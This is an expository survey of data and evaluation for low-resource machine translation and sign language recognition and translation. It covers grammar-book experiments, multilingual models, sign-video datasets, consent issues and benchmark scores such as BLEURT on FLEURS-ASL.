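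However, a grammar also contains example sentences with translations, which make it a small parallel corpus. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested this material separately from the rest of a Kalamang grammar in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*. The book has about 1,200 translated examples, which together with its word lists make up less than a fifth of the text. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash this part, the rest of the book, or both, and tested it on 100 sentences. They also fine-tuned a small NLLB model on the same examples, which took an hour on one graphics chip.

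| What the model received | chrF++ into Kalamang | chrF++ into English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, nothing | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Gemini, explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Gemini, examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Gemini, whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| NLLB, fine-tuned on the examples | 34.2 | 28.6 |

The examples alone did as well as the whole book for translation into English. The whole book scored 3.6 points higher for translation into Kalamang, but the gap shrank to 0.7 when the examples came with the linguist's word-by-word analysis. Aycock and colleagues also found that the share of the test sentences' words that appeared in the prompt predicted the scores. That would account for the small benefit of the explanations, since they mention Kalamang words too.

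The results for two larger languages agree. In Guarani, where Gemini already had some ability, adding a grammar book lowered the score from 26.6 to 22.2, while adding only the book's examples left it nearly unchanged. In Nepali, no addition made much difference. Gemini could use grammar for other purposes. It was best at telling correct Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones when given a systematic list of the language's grammatical features together with the book's examples.

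The Kalamang test is small, and Gemini 1.5 Flash was a cheap model of 2024. Models that reason much better may get more out of grammatical explanations, so the result is weak evidence about what is possible now, but stronger evidence about where to spend money. Aycock and colleagues advise collectors to gather translated sentences rather than more grammatical description. Their experiment also suggests that existing grammars are a cheap place to begin, because thousands of them already contain several hundred examples each.

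### More data or a bigger model

Meta built Omnilingual MT by further training Llama 3, an existing language model, on Bibles, dictionaries, seed sets, web text and backtranslations in over 1,000 languages. The table compares its results with those of ordinary Llama models of two sizes. The middle columns show chrF++ on BOUQuET for translation from English, grouped by how many sentence pairs exist for the target language. The last column averages over all languages and both directions.

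| Model | Parameters | 40,000 to 1 million pairs | 1,000 to 40,000 pairs | Under 1,000 pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 13.1 | 9.5 | 8.2 | 25.6 |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 23.7 | 16.2 | 14.3 | 32.9 |
| Omnilingual MT | 1 billion | 25.1 | 14.9 | 12.3 | 33.5 |
| Omnilingual MT | 8 billion | 30.8 | 18.8 | 12.6 | 36.7 |

Increasing Llama from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters raised its overall score by seven points. Training the 8-billion model on many more languages raised it by eleven, and even a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way slightly outscored the 70-billion Llama. This supports the view that data is the tighter limit, although Meta also enlarged the vocabulary to suit more scripts, so the gain did not come from data alone. Size still matters, since the 8-billion multilingual model beat the 1-billion one. For languages with fewer than 1,000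 pairs, however, the 70-billion Llama scored highest of the four models, so a larger general model is probably the better choice where there is hardly any data to add.

A language's own data also yields better translations in a model trained on many other languages. For 20 of the hardest languages, Alastruey and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama on the available parallel examples (only about 11,000 for Ngambay, a language of Chad) and had it look up similar examples while translating. Its score for translation from English rose from 9.4 to 20.1. Omnilingual MT scored 24.1 without fine-tuning or lookup, and 29.3 with both.

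### Reading a language and writing it

The figure of 1,600 languages describes how many the model covers, not how well it translates them. Alastruey and colleagues used an automatic score to estimate that the model's English translations of the Gospel of John would usually convey the main point for 440 languages, compared with 221 for NLLB-200. Only about 130 languages reached a good standard for each model. The test is also lenient, because models have probably been trained on the whole Bible, and about 30% of the verses in John closely resemble verses elsewhere in it.

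Translating into these languages is harder than translating out of them. When translating from English, the rival open models produced near-random output beyond the first 300 or 400 languages, and Omnilingual MT did so beyond about 1,200. It is unclear whether the output is good within that range, because automatic scores cannot measure how natural the style is in a language with so little text.

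Human raters scored translations in 57 language directions on a scale of 1 to 5. Omnilingual MT averaged 3.4 and the strongest open alternative averaged 2.7. For translation from a high-resource language into a low-resource one, the averages were 3.0 and 1.6. Both systems failed completely in some directions, including Spanish to Tzotzil, a Mayan language of Mexico.

Many speakers of these languages care most about translation into their own language. Costa-jussà and colleagues interviewed 44 speakers of low-resource languages, most of them immigrants in the United States and Europe. One Igbo speaker hoped that better translation would lead more people to produce knowledge in Igbo, for example on Wikipedia. A program that translates only from Igbo into English lets English speakers learn about Igbo culture but gives Igbo readers nothing new to read.

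Meta's comparison did not include the leading commercial models. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) tested several models by translating texts through sequences of languages and back, then scoring how well the original was preserved. Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged 93.0 for sequences of high-resource languages and 79.4 for low-resource ones. The next-best model, Qwen3.5, fell to 64.4, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B dropped from 79.0 to 27.8. The gap between Gemini and GPT-OSS was 14 points in high-resource languages and over 50 in low-resource ones, so a comparison made only in high-resource languages would have understated it.

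*M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark published in August, scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 0.81 and Gemini 3.5 Flash at 0.77 on the difficult part of its translation test for a second tier of languages. Fable's scores for individual languages ranged from 0.74 to 0.93, so an average can hide large differences between languages even for a leading model.

Round-trip translation, in which a model translates a text into another language and back, suits small languages because the result can be compared with the original text instead of a human translation. But a model could do well on this test while writing poor Wolof, for instance by leaving in English words that it later copies back, so someone who reads Wolof still has to check the Wolof text.

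## Datasets of individually labelled signs

Mining, backtranslation and round-trip tests all begin with written text, but no sign language has a written form in everyday use. Deaf signers usually read and write another language, such as English or Russian, so a model has to learn a sign language from video. In the sign datasets that most resemble ImageNet, each short clip shows one person making one sign and has a label that names the sign.

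### How sign languages work

About 70 million deaf people use a sign language as their main language, according to *ASL Citizen* (Desai, Berger and colleagues, 2023). *Nothing about us without us* (Atwell, Bragg and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 200 sign languages and reports that only 78 of 193 countries legally recognise any. Each sign language has its own vocabulary and grammar, separate from those of the surrounding spoken language. For example, *MS-ASL* (Vaezi Joze and Koller) notes that American Sign Language (ASL) has different signs for the English word "run" when it means running on foot, running for office, running away or running a business, but nearly the same sign for "clean" and "nice".

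A sign combines a handshape, a location on or near the body and a movement, much as a spoken word combines sounds, but the parts occur together. The mouth, eyes, head and shoulders add meaning at the same time. In Russian Sign Language the hands do the same thing for "fly" as for "wing", and for "sheep" as for "angry". Signers also use the space in front of them, for example by moving a handshape that stands for a vehicle the way the vehicle moved.

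Linguists name a sign with a gloss, usually one or more words of the local spoken language in capitals, such as LOBSTER or HAD_ENOUGH. A gloss does not show how to make the sign, is not a translation, and can be ambiguous. Desai, De Meulder and colleagues (2024), in *Systemic Biases in Sign Language AI Research*, found that the popular dataset WLASL uses PRESENT for both a gift and the present time, which are different signs. It also lists DORM and DORMITORY as two categories although they are the same sign. Some linguists' databases number their glosses to avoid ambiguity, so that BOW_1 is a hair ornament and BOW_2 is for archery.

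### Collecting the clips

Three of the best-known datasets reuse existing video. For MS-ASL, published in 2018, two Microsoft researchers took clips from public video sites, where ASL students and teachers post a lot of practice material. They took the labels from titles, captions and on-screen text, and checked about a quarter of the clips by hand. Li, Rodriguez Opazo and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Deep Sign Language Recognition from Video*, built WLASL from teaching websites and YouTube tutorials. They began with 68,129 videos of 20,863 glosses, dropped every gloss with fewer than seven videos, and had 2,000 glosses left after further cleaning.

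The Romanian dataset RoCoISLR (Rîpanu, Hotnog and colleagues, 2025) makes no such cut, and two-thirds of its 5,892 glosses have only one clip. It combines clips from two sign-language websites with a batch from unknown sources.

Three other teams asked signers to record new clips. ASL Citizen's contributors watched a sign on a website, then filmed themselves making it with their own webcams. PopSign's clips came from a phone app and provide data for a game that teaches signs to hearing parents, because 95% of deaf children have hearing parents. Starner, Sridhar and colleagues chose its 250 signs from a standard checklist of children's early vocabulary (*PopSign ASL v1.0*). Sber, a Russian company, recorded Logos through a crowdsourcing site with help from the All-Russian Society of the Deaf (Ovodov, Surovtsev and colleagues, 2025, *Logos as a Well-Tempered Pre-train for Sign Language Recognition*).

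The table lists the six datasets in order of clips per sign. Accuracy is how often a model's first guess was right in the dataset makers' own tests.

| Dataset | Sign language | Signs | Clips | Clips per sign | Signers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoCoISLR | Romanian | 5,892 | 9,141 | 1.55 | 25 | 34.1% (on 1,926 signs) |
| WLASL | American | 2,000 | 21,083 | 10.5 | 119 | 32.5% |
| MS-ASL | American | 1,000 | 25,513 | 25.5 | 222 | 57.7% |
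| ASL Citizen | American | 2,731 | 83,399 | 30.5 | 52 | 63.1% |
| Logos | Russian | 2,004 | 199,668 | 100 | 381 | 97.9% |
| PopSign | American | 250 | 200,686 | 803 | 47 | 84% |

The ImageNet contest set had 1,281 training photographs per category, more than 800 times as many examples as RoCoISLR has per sign. Only PopSign comes close, with 803 clips per sign, but it has an eighth as many signs as WLASL. Its clips came from 47 people, so each person recorded every sign about 17 times. Repeated clips of one person in the same room give a model much less to learn from than the same number of clips of different people.

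### Reading the accuracy figures

The accuracies are not comparable, mainly because the tests differ in whether their signers also appear in the training data. WLASL's split does not keep signers apart, so the same person could appear in both training and test clips. Desai and colleagues tested the public WLASL model on ASL Citizen clips of people who were not in its training data, using 1,075 signs that both datasets contain. Its accuracy fell from 32.5% to 8.5%. The same type of network trained on ASL Citizen reached 74.2%.

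Part of that gap exists because the test favoured the ASL Citizen network. Its training clips came from the same website as the test clips, and all the contributors had copied the same model signer. Still, a dictionary or a game has to work for people who aren't in the training data, and 8.5% accuracy is too low for either. Even the ASL Citizen network's accuracy varied widely between people, from 43% to 75%.

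Accuracy also depends on vocabulary size. In MS-ASL, the same network got 81.8% right when choosing among 100 signs and 57.7% among 1,000. Researchers still use WLASL and MS-ASL as standard tests, and WLASL results should also be read with vocabulary size in mind. According to *Sign Language Recognition in the Age of LLMs* (2026), the best accuracy on WLASL's 300 most common signs is 89.97%, but the Logos team's best on all 2,000 is 66.8%.

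The 34.1% accuracy on RoCoISLR is hard to interpret. Rîpanu and colleagues could test only the 1,926 signs with at least two clips. They held back one clip of each sign for testing, which left an average of 1.7 per sign for training. Random guessing would be right one time in 1,926, so the network learned a good deal. However, all the clips have plain backgrounds, and with only 25 signers, most of the signers in the test clips almost certainly appeared in training too. Rîpanu and colleagues suspect that their models learned the look of particular signers and cameras.

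Desai and colleagues also measured the effect of adding clips by training the same network on a quarter, a half and three-quarters of the ASL Citizen training clips and testing each version on the same 11 new signers.

| Training clips per sign | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 4 | 16.2% |
| 7 | 48.1% |
| 11 | 59.2% |
| 15 | 63.1% |

Most of the improvement comes early. Between 11 clips and 15 the error falls from 40.8% to 36.9%, which gives a steepness in the learning-curve formula of

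*b* = ln(40.8 ÷ 36.9) ÷ ln(40,154 ÷ 30,116) = 0.35

Halving the remaining error would then take about seven times as many clips (2^(1/0.35)), or roughly 100 per sign. This estimate is weak because the curve is based on one step of one experiment. It is plausible that signs need far fewer examples than ImageNet's average of 1,281 images per class, because clips of a person facing a camera vary much less than photographs of dogs.

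### From photographs to gestures to signs

Most sign recognisers start from networks trained on something else, and ImageNet is often the first step. The trick is to turn an image filter into a video filter. Sarhan and Frintrop, in *Transfer Learning for Videos*, describe how a widely used network called I3D does this. I3D stacks *t* copies of each image filter, one for each of *t* successive frames, and divides every weight by *t*:

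video weight = image weight ÷ *t*

If nothing moves, the *t* frames are identical, and the video filter gives the same output as the image filter does for a single frame. Training on video then makes the copies of the image filter differ from one another. The training videos usually come from Kinetics, a set of clips of people doing things such as kayaking and skydiving.

Sarhan and Frintrop tested each step on 249 types of gesture performed by 21 people. A network that started from random weights got 45.2% right, one pretrained on Kinetics got 58.2%, and one that started from ImageNet filters before being pretrained on Kinetics got 62.1%. Kinetics' videos of moving people thus added 13 percentage points, and ImageNet's photographs added another 3.9, although the task itself contains no photographs.

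Pretraining on videos of signing works better still. Vaezi Joze and Koller got 81.8% on their 100-sign test after pretraining on ImageNet and Kinetics, and 85.3% after pretraining on 200 signs instead. The 200 signs included the 100, so the network had already been trained on the same training clips, though not on the test signers. Desai and colleagues used pretrained networks without fine-tuning, labelling each new clip with the sign of the training clip it most resembled. Accuracy was 0.4% with Kinetics features, 9.9% with WLASL features and 58.0% with ASL Citizen features. A network pretrained on Kinetics is therefore a useful starting point, but it can't tell signs apart without further training. ImageNet pretraining gave medical researchers a similarly limited benefit on X-rays.

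The strongest evidence on reusing a network between sign languages comes from Logos. Ovodov and colleagues trained a network on the Russian clips, froze it, and trained only a new final layer on a Turkish dataset and on WLASL. They then repeated this with just a few clips per sign.

| Training | Turkish, 226 signs | American, 2,000 signs |
|---|---|---|
| No Russian clips, all target clips | 96.6% | 60.9% |
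| Russian clips, then all target clips | 97.3% | 62.4% |
| Russian clips, then 10 target clips per sign | 90.2% | 61.1% |
| Russian clips, then 3 per sign | 84.0% | 54.1% |
| Russian clips, then 1 per sign | 82.4% | 37.1% |

The Russian-trained network, given one American clip per sign, beat the 32.5% that WLASL's makers had reached in 2019 with all their clips. Some of that gain is due to a better type of network, which got 60.9% when trained on all the WLASL clips without any Russian ones. The best results came from training on the Russian, Turkish and American clips together, with a separate final layer for each language.

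The network had evidently learned features of signing that apply beyond Russian, and was not just matching each foreign sign to its nearest Russian lookalike. The Logos team tested this by replacing each Russian sign the network predicted with the American sign it most often went with, and accuracy on WLASL fell to 23.6%.

Results on WLASL depended heavily on the source dataset. Pretraining on the Turkish set gave only 28.5%, and pretraining on a large Australian set gave 45.2%. The Australian set has about 282,000 recordings, more than Logos, but they show about 70,700 performances by 76 signers, filmed in a laboratory from four angles. In Logos, 381 people filmed themselves in many different places. The greater variety in Logos probably explains much of the difference in results, although the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

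This is good news for small sign languages, because many of them have a video dictionary and little else. Dictionaries usually have one clip per sign, and so does most of RoCoISLR. *Isolated Sign Language Recognition for Icelandic Sign Language* (2026) describes an online dictionary of about 13,000 signs and phrases, and its dataset has 33 signers. The vocabulary is varied and includes "Algeria", "hippopotamus" and "browned potatoes". The Romanian team started from ImageNet and Kinetics weights, so a network pretrained on another sign language might well do better on the same clips.

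### Who can label a sign

ImageNet was cheap to label because almost any adult could check a label in half a second, but very few adults can check the label on a sign. Li, Rodriguez Opazo and colleagues considered crowdsourcing infeasible for this reason, and the MS-ASL and gesture researchers took much the same view.

ASL Citizen and PopSign avoided this by giving signers the label before recording them, so nobody had to identify the sign afterwards and reviewers only had to spot failures. PopSign's 15 reviewers needed training but no prior expertise in signing, and each checked nearly 15,000 clips for a recognisable sign that matched an example.

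The method is cheap. ASL Citizen paid contributors a $30 gift card for every 300 signs, or ten cents a clip, according to Microsoft Research's page on the dataset. At that rate its 83,399 clips cost about $8,300, not counting the researchers' time or the model signer's pay. Matching ImageNet's 1,281 examples for all 2,731 signs would take 3.5 million clips and about $350,000, which a large company could afford. It would also take nearly 1,300 people, each recording the entire vocabulary once, and only 22 people recorded the entire vocabulary for ASL Citizen. For a language with a few thousand signers, the number of willing people would limit the dataset long before money did.

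Having contributors copy a sign shown on screen also narrows the dataset, because it leaves out the different signs they might use themselves. Signs for the same thing vary by region, age and community. MS-ASL mentions five common signs for "computer", and many Black signers in the United States use a distinct variety of ASL. PopSign kept the clips in which people used another version of a sign, an average of 141 per sign, but separated them from the clips meant for the game.

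Prompts cannot replace expert labour for look-alike signs. WLASL has 334 categories that belong to groups of signs with the same hand movements, and its makers note that "wish" and "hungry" are one sign whose meaning depends on context. To group such signs, the Logos team used a network to find the ten most similar signs for each of the 2,863 glosses. Five deaf experts then judged which pairs differed only in the face or body, or not at all. After three more rounds of checking, 2,004 groups remained.

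With look-alike signs grouped, the network named the correct group 97.9% of the time. A version trained on the separate glosses named the exact gloss 87.0% of the time, and 76.5% on the look-alike signs alone. Grouping also made the network slightly better at signs with no lookalike, and better for reuse on Turkish and American clips. But for a learner who wants to know whether someone signed "sheep" or "angry", accuracy on exact glosses is the relevant measure. *JSL-DC* (2026), which introduces a Japanese dataset, lists several collections of more than 100,000 clips and finds that only one marks the signs that handshape alone can't distinguish. It adds that many datasets use novices imitating signs, and that Deaf linguists rarely do the labelling.

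### Consent and control

Neither ImageNet's makers nor WLASL's asked the people in their pictures or videos for permission. RoCoISLR's makers argue that European rules allow the use of public websites for non-commercial research, but they cannot name the source of some clips.

After an explanation in ASL, ASL Citizen's contributors agreed to have their videos published with their faces visible. They could delete clips or withdraw only until the release. PopSign's participants also consented to public use of identifiable video. Logos's makers paid contributors in line with an interpreter's average salary and gave them a consent form only in written Russian, reasoning that all of them read it fluently. The makers acknowledge that others could use the clips for surveillance.

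Consent to appear in a dataset doesn't settle who decides what the dataset is for. This question is the main concern of Desai, De Meulder and colleagues, five deaf and hard-of-hearing researchers who reviewed 101 papers on sign-language AI from 2021 to 2023. In 64 of the papers, the main stated motive was communication barriers between deaf and hearing people. The reviewers object that this treats sign languages as an access problem, even though most deaf people already have ways of dealing with hearing society. They also say it leaves little room for studying the languages themselves.

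The reviewers also found 43 public datasets, of which 12 did not disclose who was signing. Three used only broadcast interpreters, most of whom are hearing, yet 41 of the 60 papers on continuous signing relied on those three. A model trained on interpreters may fail to understand deaf people, who would then have to change how they sign to suit the machine. The reviewers are just as critical of how models are pretrained. Of 42 pretrained video models, 24 used only data without signing, such as ImageNet and Kinetics, and no paper checked whether higher average accuracy came with lower accuracy on particular signs. The Logos results show that pretraining on signs clearly helps overall, but they are also averages, so they could hide losses on particular signs.

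Two of the five had worked on ASL Citizen, and they include it in their criticism. The project recruited "fluent signers" from trusted groups, which it never defined. They argue that such standards tend to favour people who learned to sign early, although most deaf children have hearing parents and many learn late. They want Deaf researchers to lead the field, using a capital D for people who identify with the signing community and its culture. They warn that this could become a token gesture if it only promotes people who already have influence. A year later, *Deaf in AI* (2025) describes a field that non-disabled and often non-signing people still dominate.

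The review does not measure whether Deaf-led projects produce better systems. ASL Citizen, in which Deaf researchers took part at every stage, suggests they can, but it was also four times the size of WLASL, so nobody can separate the effect of Deaf participation from the effect of size.

Atwell and colleagues surveyed deaf people with a questionnaire in ten written languages. They contacted more than 120 people and organisations in 35 countries and posted in 39 Facebook groups. Between June 2024 and May 2025 they got 42 replies, from 21 deaf, 12 hard-of-hearing and 9 hearing people. The two most common worries, with 28 votes each, were that hearing people would make money from the technology and that few deaf people were leading or contributing to it. Among deaf respondents, 81% chose the worry about money.

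When asked whether people should develop the technology, 62% of deaf and 67% of hard-of-hearing respondents still said yes, compared with 89% of hearing ones. A third of the 33 deaf and hard-of-hearing respondents chose "other", mostly attaching conditions such as involving Deaf researchers at every step, and only one said no. More than 80% of the 33 expected services to become more widely available, but some worried that the technology would replace human interpreters, and one expected it to make hearing people less willing to accommodate deaf people's language needs.

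The survey had 21 deaf respondents, so one person shifts a percentage by almost five points. It was also conducted online and in writing, and its authors are all hearing, as Atwell and colleagues acknowledge. It is therefore a weak guide to how common each view is worldwide. The finding that support depends on who is in charge is more secure, because the Deaf reviewers had independently argued the same thing.

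### Why naming signs is not translating

About half of the 101 papers in the Deaf-led review relied on glosses, and many of them treated a string of glosses as a translation. ASL Citizen warns against using its clips alone for translation, and PopSign lists it as an unsuitable use.

A program that recognises 63% of signs correctly would get ten in a row right about 1% of the time, if its errors were independent. At 97.9% accuracy, it would do so about 81% of the time. Context could correct some mistakes, as it does for people, but real signing is harder to recognise than the clips. In a sentence, each sign blends into the next and the boundaries are not marked. Signers also spell out names letter by letter, raise their eyebrows or tilt their heads to convey grammar, and point to places in the air that they have assigned to people.

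Much of signing has no gloss. Dictionaries cover the settled vocabulary but not the signs that signers make up as they go to depict how something looks or moves. A program that turns video into glosses and then glosses into English loses whatever the glosses leave out. Even a perfect list of glosses would be in ASL's word order and would omit the facial expressions and use of space that show who did what to whom.

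With ASL Citizen, the right sign was among the network's ten best guesses 91% of the time, which would be accurate enough for the intended use, a dictionary that lets someone look up a sign by making it. However, the contributors were fluent, and the learners who most need such a dictionary will sign less clearly. Translation requires recordings of continuous signing paired with whole sentences, and captioned video is the largest source of these.

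## Sign language translation from captioned video

Many videos of signing have captions in English, German or another written language, so researchers can use them without labelling individual signs. Captions are weak labels because they are written for viewers, may appear a few seconds early or late, and don't show which sign goes with which word. But they also convey what signers express by pointing or by depicting a movement, for which there is no gloss. Mercanoglu Sincan, Pelykh and colleagues (2027), in *Machine Translation for Sign Languages*, cite an estimate that settled vocabulary may make up less than 60% of signing.

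### How the translation works

The Google researcher Garrett Tanzer, who had earlier run the Kalamang grammar-book test, built a simple system of this kind. Tanzer (2024), in *FLEURS-ASL*, describes the steps:

1. MediaPipe Holistic, a Google program, finds points on the signer's hands, face and body in every frame. Tanzer kept 85 of these pose landmarks, each with three coordinates, for 15 frames a second. Each frame becomes 255 numbers.
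2. A layer of learned weights turns the 255 numbers into a list as long as the ones a language model uses to represent words.
3. These lists go into T5, a language model that Google had already trained on text. T5 handles each frame like a word in a foreign language and writes English one word piece at a time.
4. Training compares the output with the caption, using the same loss as AlexNet for each word piece.

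A 34-second clip, the longest this model accepts, comes to about 130,000 numbers. AlexNet took in more than that for a single photograph.

T5 serves the same purpose here as networks pretrained on ImageNet did for Girshick's team. Its pretraining already covers English grammar and vocabulary, so the videos are needed only for learning how movements relate to English. The drawback, as in neural translation of text, is that the output stays fluent even when it misrepresents the signing.

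The timing of captions is a bigger problem. Television subtitles follow the speech, while the interpreter signs a little behind it. According to *Lost in Translation, Found in Embeddings* (Jang, Chung and colleagues, 2025), an expert needs 10 to 15 hours to match the subtitles to the signing in one hour of video. At that rate, 100,000 hours of video would take 500 people at least a year. Tanzer avoided most of this work by cutting clips at random points and training the model to write all the captions that fell inside each clip, usually with their start and end times. A caption that is a second or two off usually still falls inside the right clip.

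Landmarks leave out the signer's clothes, the room and the image of the face, which gives the signer some privacy and the model fewer accidental patterns to learn. They also leave out the tongue and can't describe a hand with a missing or extra finger. Tanzer calls the approach "fundamentally flawed" for these reasons, although he used it. Jang and colleagues added a small greyscale video of the lips, which raised accuracy from 75.2% to 78.4% on a test of identifying single signs made by British television interpreters.

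### From 80 hours to 100,000

PHOENIX-2014T, from 2018, was the standard test for several years. It has about 8,000 signed sentences from German weather forecasts, so a program could do well on it by learning only the vocabulary of weather. How2Sign, from 2021, has 79 hours of instructional videos in American Sign Language (ASL), recorded in a studio by 11 signers. Later collections came mostly from the web, and their makers checked them less and less.

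| Collection | Year | Sign languages | Hours | Who checked the captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How2Sign | 2021 | American | 79 | People matched every sentence by hand |
| YouTube-ASL | 2023 | American | 984 | Three native signers, over several months |
| YouTube-SL-25 | 2024 | More than 25 | 3,207 | One researcher, over four days |
| Google's unfiltered set | 2024 | Up to 80 | About 6,600 | Nobody |
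| SL2T's training data | 2026 | More than 50 | More than 100,000 | Not stated |

Tanzer and Zhang (2024) describe the method behind the fast check in *YouTube-SL-25*. They searched YouTube for videos tagged as being about sign language and kept those with captions uploaded by a person, which left 81,623 candidates. Hiring native signers of dozens of languages to watch them all would have been slow and expensive, so Tanzer, a hearing learner of several sign languages, went through them channel by channel over a long weekend. He watched a few videos from each of the largest channels and accepted or rejected most channels as a whole.

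Tanzer could sort videos in sign languages he didn't know, because signers in most languages mark the end of a phrase with a pause, a tilt of the head or a movement of the eyebrows, which lets a viewer tell whether the captions change at the right moments. Videos with no soundtrack almost always have well-timed captions, because somebody wrote them for the signing. Tanzer then checked a random sample of 100 accepted videos. One did not belong in the collection, another was borderline and three were loose signed versions of songs. He did both the sorting and the audit himself, whereas ImageNet's makers had used independent checkers.

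YouTube-SL-25 covers its 55 languages very unevenly. ASL has 1,394 hours, 43% of the total, while just over half of the languages have 13 hours or fewer. Sign languages from Africa, most of Latin America and much of Asia are almost absent. Most of the candidate videos from Central and South America showed live events with a small interpreter in the picture and badly timed captions, so Tanzer rejected them. For many of these languages, the largest collection is JWSign, which consists of Bible translations. It has 184 hours of Mexican Sign Language, compared with 4 hours in YouTube-SL-25.

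Zhang, Tanzer and Firat (2024), in *Scaling Sign Language Translation*, dropped the human check and used all of the roughly 6,600 hours the search had found. They argued that the usual advice to prefer good data over plentiful data depends on having a large supply of good data, which no sign language has.

In August 2026 Google introduced SL2T (sign-language-to-text). According to Google DeepMind's *Putting sign language AI into users’ hands* (2026), Google trained it on more than 100,000 hours of video in over 50 sign languages, about a quarter of it in ASL. That is over a thousand times the size of How2Sign and close to the 120,000 transcribed hours that Meta used for Omnilingual ASR, though Meta's hours were spread over 1,600 languages. Google collected some of the data with Deaf partners, but its announcement gives no breakdown by source, so outsiders can't tell how much of the growth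 came from new recordings and how much from looser filtering.

### A shared test for signing

Most of the older sign language tests came from the same recordings as the training data, often with the same people signing. FLEURS-ASL is independent of any training set. It extends FLORES, the common test for text translation, so results for ASL can be compared with results for some 200 written languages.

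Tanzer commissioned five Certified Deaf Interpreters, deaf professionals with native or near-native signing, to translate FLORES sentences into ASL on video. They spent five to six hours preparing for each hour of finished translation, or roughly 40 hours for the 1,749 sentences, which fill 7.5 hours of video. Finding the interpreters was harder, because few are used to translating from written English and fewer still want their work online. A signed translation also can't be edited afterwards, so one slip may mean recording a whole article again.

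The main score is BLEURT. Unlike BLEU, it is a language model, trained on people's ratings of translations to estimate how similar a translation is in meaning to the reference sentence. Researchers multiply the result by 100, but it is not the percentage of sentences that are right, and in practice the scale doesn't start at zero. In 2024 Tanzer gave 40 of the ASL clips to three general-purpose AI models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. He found that none had any real understanding of ASL, but they still scored between 20.6 and 32.2. He attributed the differences to the length of their answers.

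| System | Hours of captioned signing | Tested on | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2024 | No specific training | 40 sentences | 32.2 |
| Tanzer's baseline, 2024 | 984 | All five signers | 37.2 |
| Tanzer and Zhang, 2024 | 3,207 | All five signers | 40.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | About 6,600 | One signer, 353 sentences | 52.7 |
| Jang and colleagues, 2025 | About 2,700 | Five signers, 1,110 sentences | 59.5 |
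| One Deaf translator, 2024 | Not applicable | 40 sentences | 64.6 |
| SL2T, 2026 | More than 100,000 | Another subset | 70 |

All the models ran zero-shot, meaning that none of them had trained on FLEURS-ASL's own videos.

### Why the scores do not form a learning curve

It is tempting to plot these scores against the hours and fit the learning-curve formula. But nearly everything else changed along with the hours.

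The scores of 52.7 and 70 come from different tests. The 52.7 comes from a single interpreter, and the interpreters differ a good deal; one took 10.3 seconds over a typical sentence and another took 22.7. SL2T's 70 comes from a subset that Tanzer set aside for models that first fine-tune on the same signers, which SL2T did not do.

Zhang and colleagues also changed the model, trying three families of text model in three sizes each. On the same 6,600 hours, one version scored 24.6 and another scored 52.7, so the choice of text model alone could change the score by 28 points. Bigger models weren't reliably better, and T5 itself did badly. The best result, the 52.7 in the table, came from a version that reads and writes text letter by letter, which may help with names that signers spell out.

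Jang's team beat the 6,600-hour result with 2,700 hours of video, all of it American or British signing. A program had already shifted the timing of the BBC subtitles to match the interpreter. The system also used lip movements and, because one sign lasts many frames, a component that summarizes a short stretch of movement at a time. The team had first trained the landmark and lip networks to name single signs, using 3.5 million short clips labelled by a program, so the system learned from sign labels as well as captions. They did the large-scale training on only four graphics cards.

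Better design thus raised the score at least as much as several thousand more hours of video did. Nobody outside Google can tell how much of SL2T's lead comes from its data, because nobody has trained a different model on the same video or trained SL2T on less of it.

### Whether 70 beats a person

SL2T's score is 5.4 points above the Deaf translator's, but the comparison is much weaker than it looks.

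The human score comes from one translator, a native signer with professional experience in sign language education, who saw 40 sentences as isolated clips. If single sentences typically score about 20 points above or below the average, the average of 40 is uncertain by about 3 points (20 ÷ √40). Another 40 sentences, or another translator, could easily have closed the gap. Tanzer warns that the sample may not be representative.

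The reference is the English sentence that the interpreter started from, which the translator never saw. Even a translator who translates the signing faithfully loses points for whatever the interpreter rephrased or left out. Tanzer thought the translations looked good despite their scores. The most interesting errors were visual. In one, the translator read "6,500" as "2,500" because the angle of the interpreter's hand hid one finger behind another.

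A model may have an advantage over a person on this test because the FLORES sentences come from public web articles that have probably been part of many models' training text. SL2T's published examples are paraphrases rather than copies, which is evidence against simple recall, but a model trained on an article could still guess an unclear sign more easily. Tanzer also worked on SL2T, so its team knew the test well, though the test is public and any team can study it.

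Scores on the older How2Sign test call for even more caution. A fluent signer scored 56.6 on a small part of it, and Jang's model, after fine-tuning on How2Sign, scored 58.7 on the whole test. Tanzer and others found in 2024 that isolated How2Sign clips often make no sense even to people who sign. Half of them last less than 5.3 seconds, and a signer may point to a person introduced several sentences earlier, whom the clip doesn't identify. A model trained on 50 hours of How2Sign can guess better because it has learned the usual topics of the how-to videos. FLEURS-ASL's sentences are longer and easier to understand alone, and the translator's BLEU score rose only from 13.0 on single sentences to 13.5 with the whole article to watch.

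Machine translation looks even better when measured by BLEU. Jang's model had already matched the Deaf translator's BLEU score of 13.0 on FLEURS-ASL, although it was five points behind on BLEURT. A score of 13.0 would look like a failure to anyone used to BLEU scores for text. Zhang and colleagues also checked whether models that scored well before fine-tuning still did so afterwards. The rank correlation was 0.58 for BLEURT and only 0.35 for BLEU.

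Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues criticise the field's scores for measuring the linguistic quality of the output poorly. BLEU and BLEURT compare one written sentence with another, so neither can show whether a model identified a question from a raised eyebrow or from the words.

### Learning from other sign languages

The best-controlled evidence on the effect of more data comes from adding other sign languages. Tanzer and Zhang trained one copy of a small model on the 1,400 hours of American Sign Language (ASL) in YouTube-SL-25, and another on the whole collection, which includes more than 1,800 hours of other sign languages. The extra hours raised the zero-shot score on FLEURS-ASL from 33.7 to 40.1, but made little difference on How2Sign without fine-tuning (30.2 and 29.7).

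They also fine-tuned each model on small collections in three Swiss sign languages, for which YouTube-SL-25 has 18 hours, 2 hours and 1 hour of video. The table gives BLEURT scores after fine-tuning.

| Test | No signing beforehand | American only | All languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| American (How2Sign) | 31.2 | 46.6 | 47.9 |
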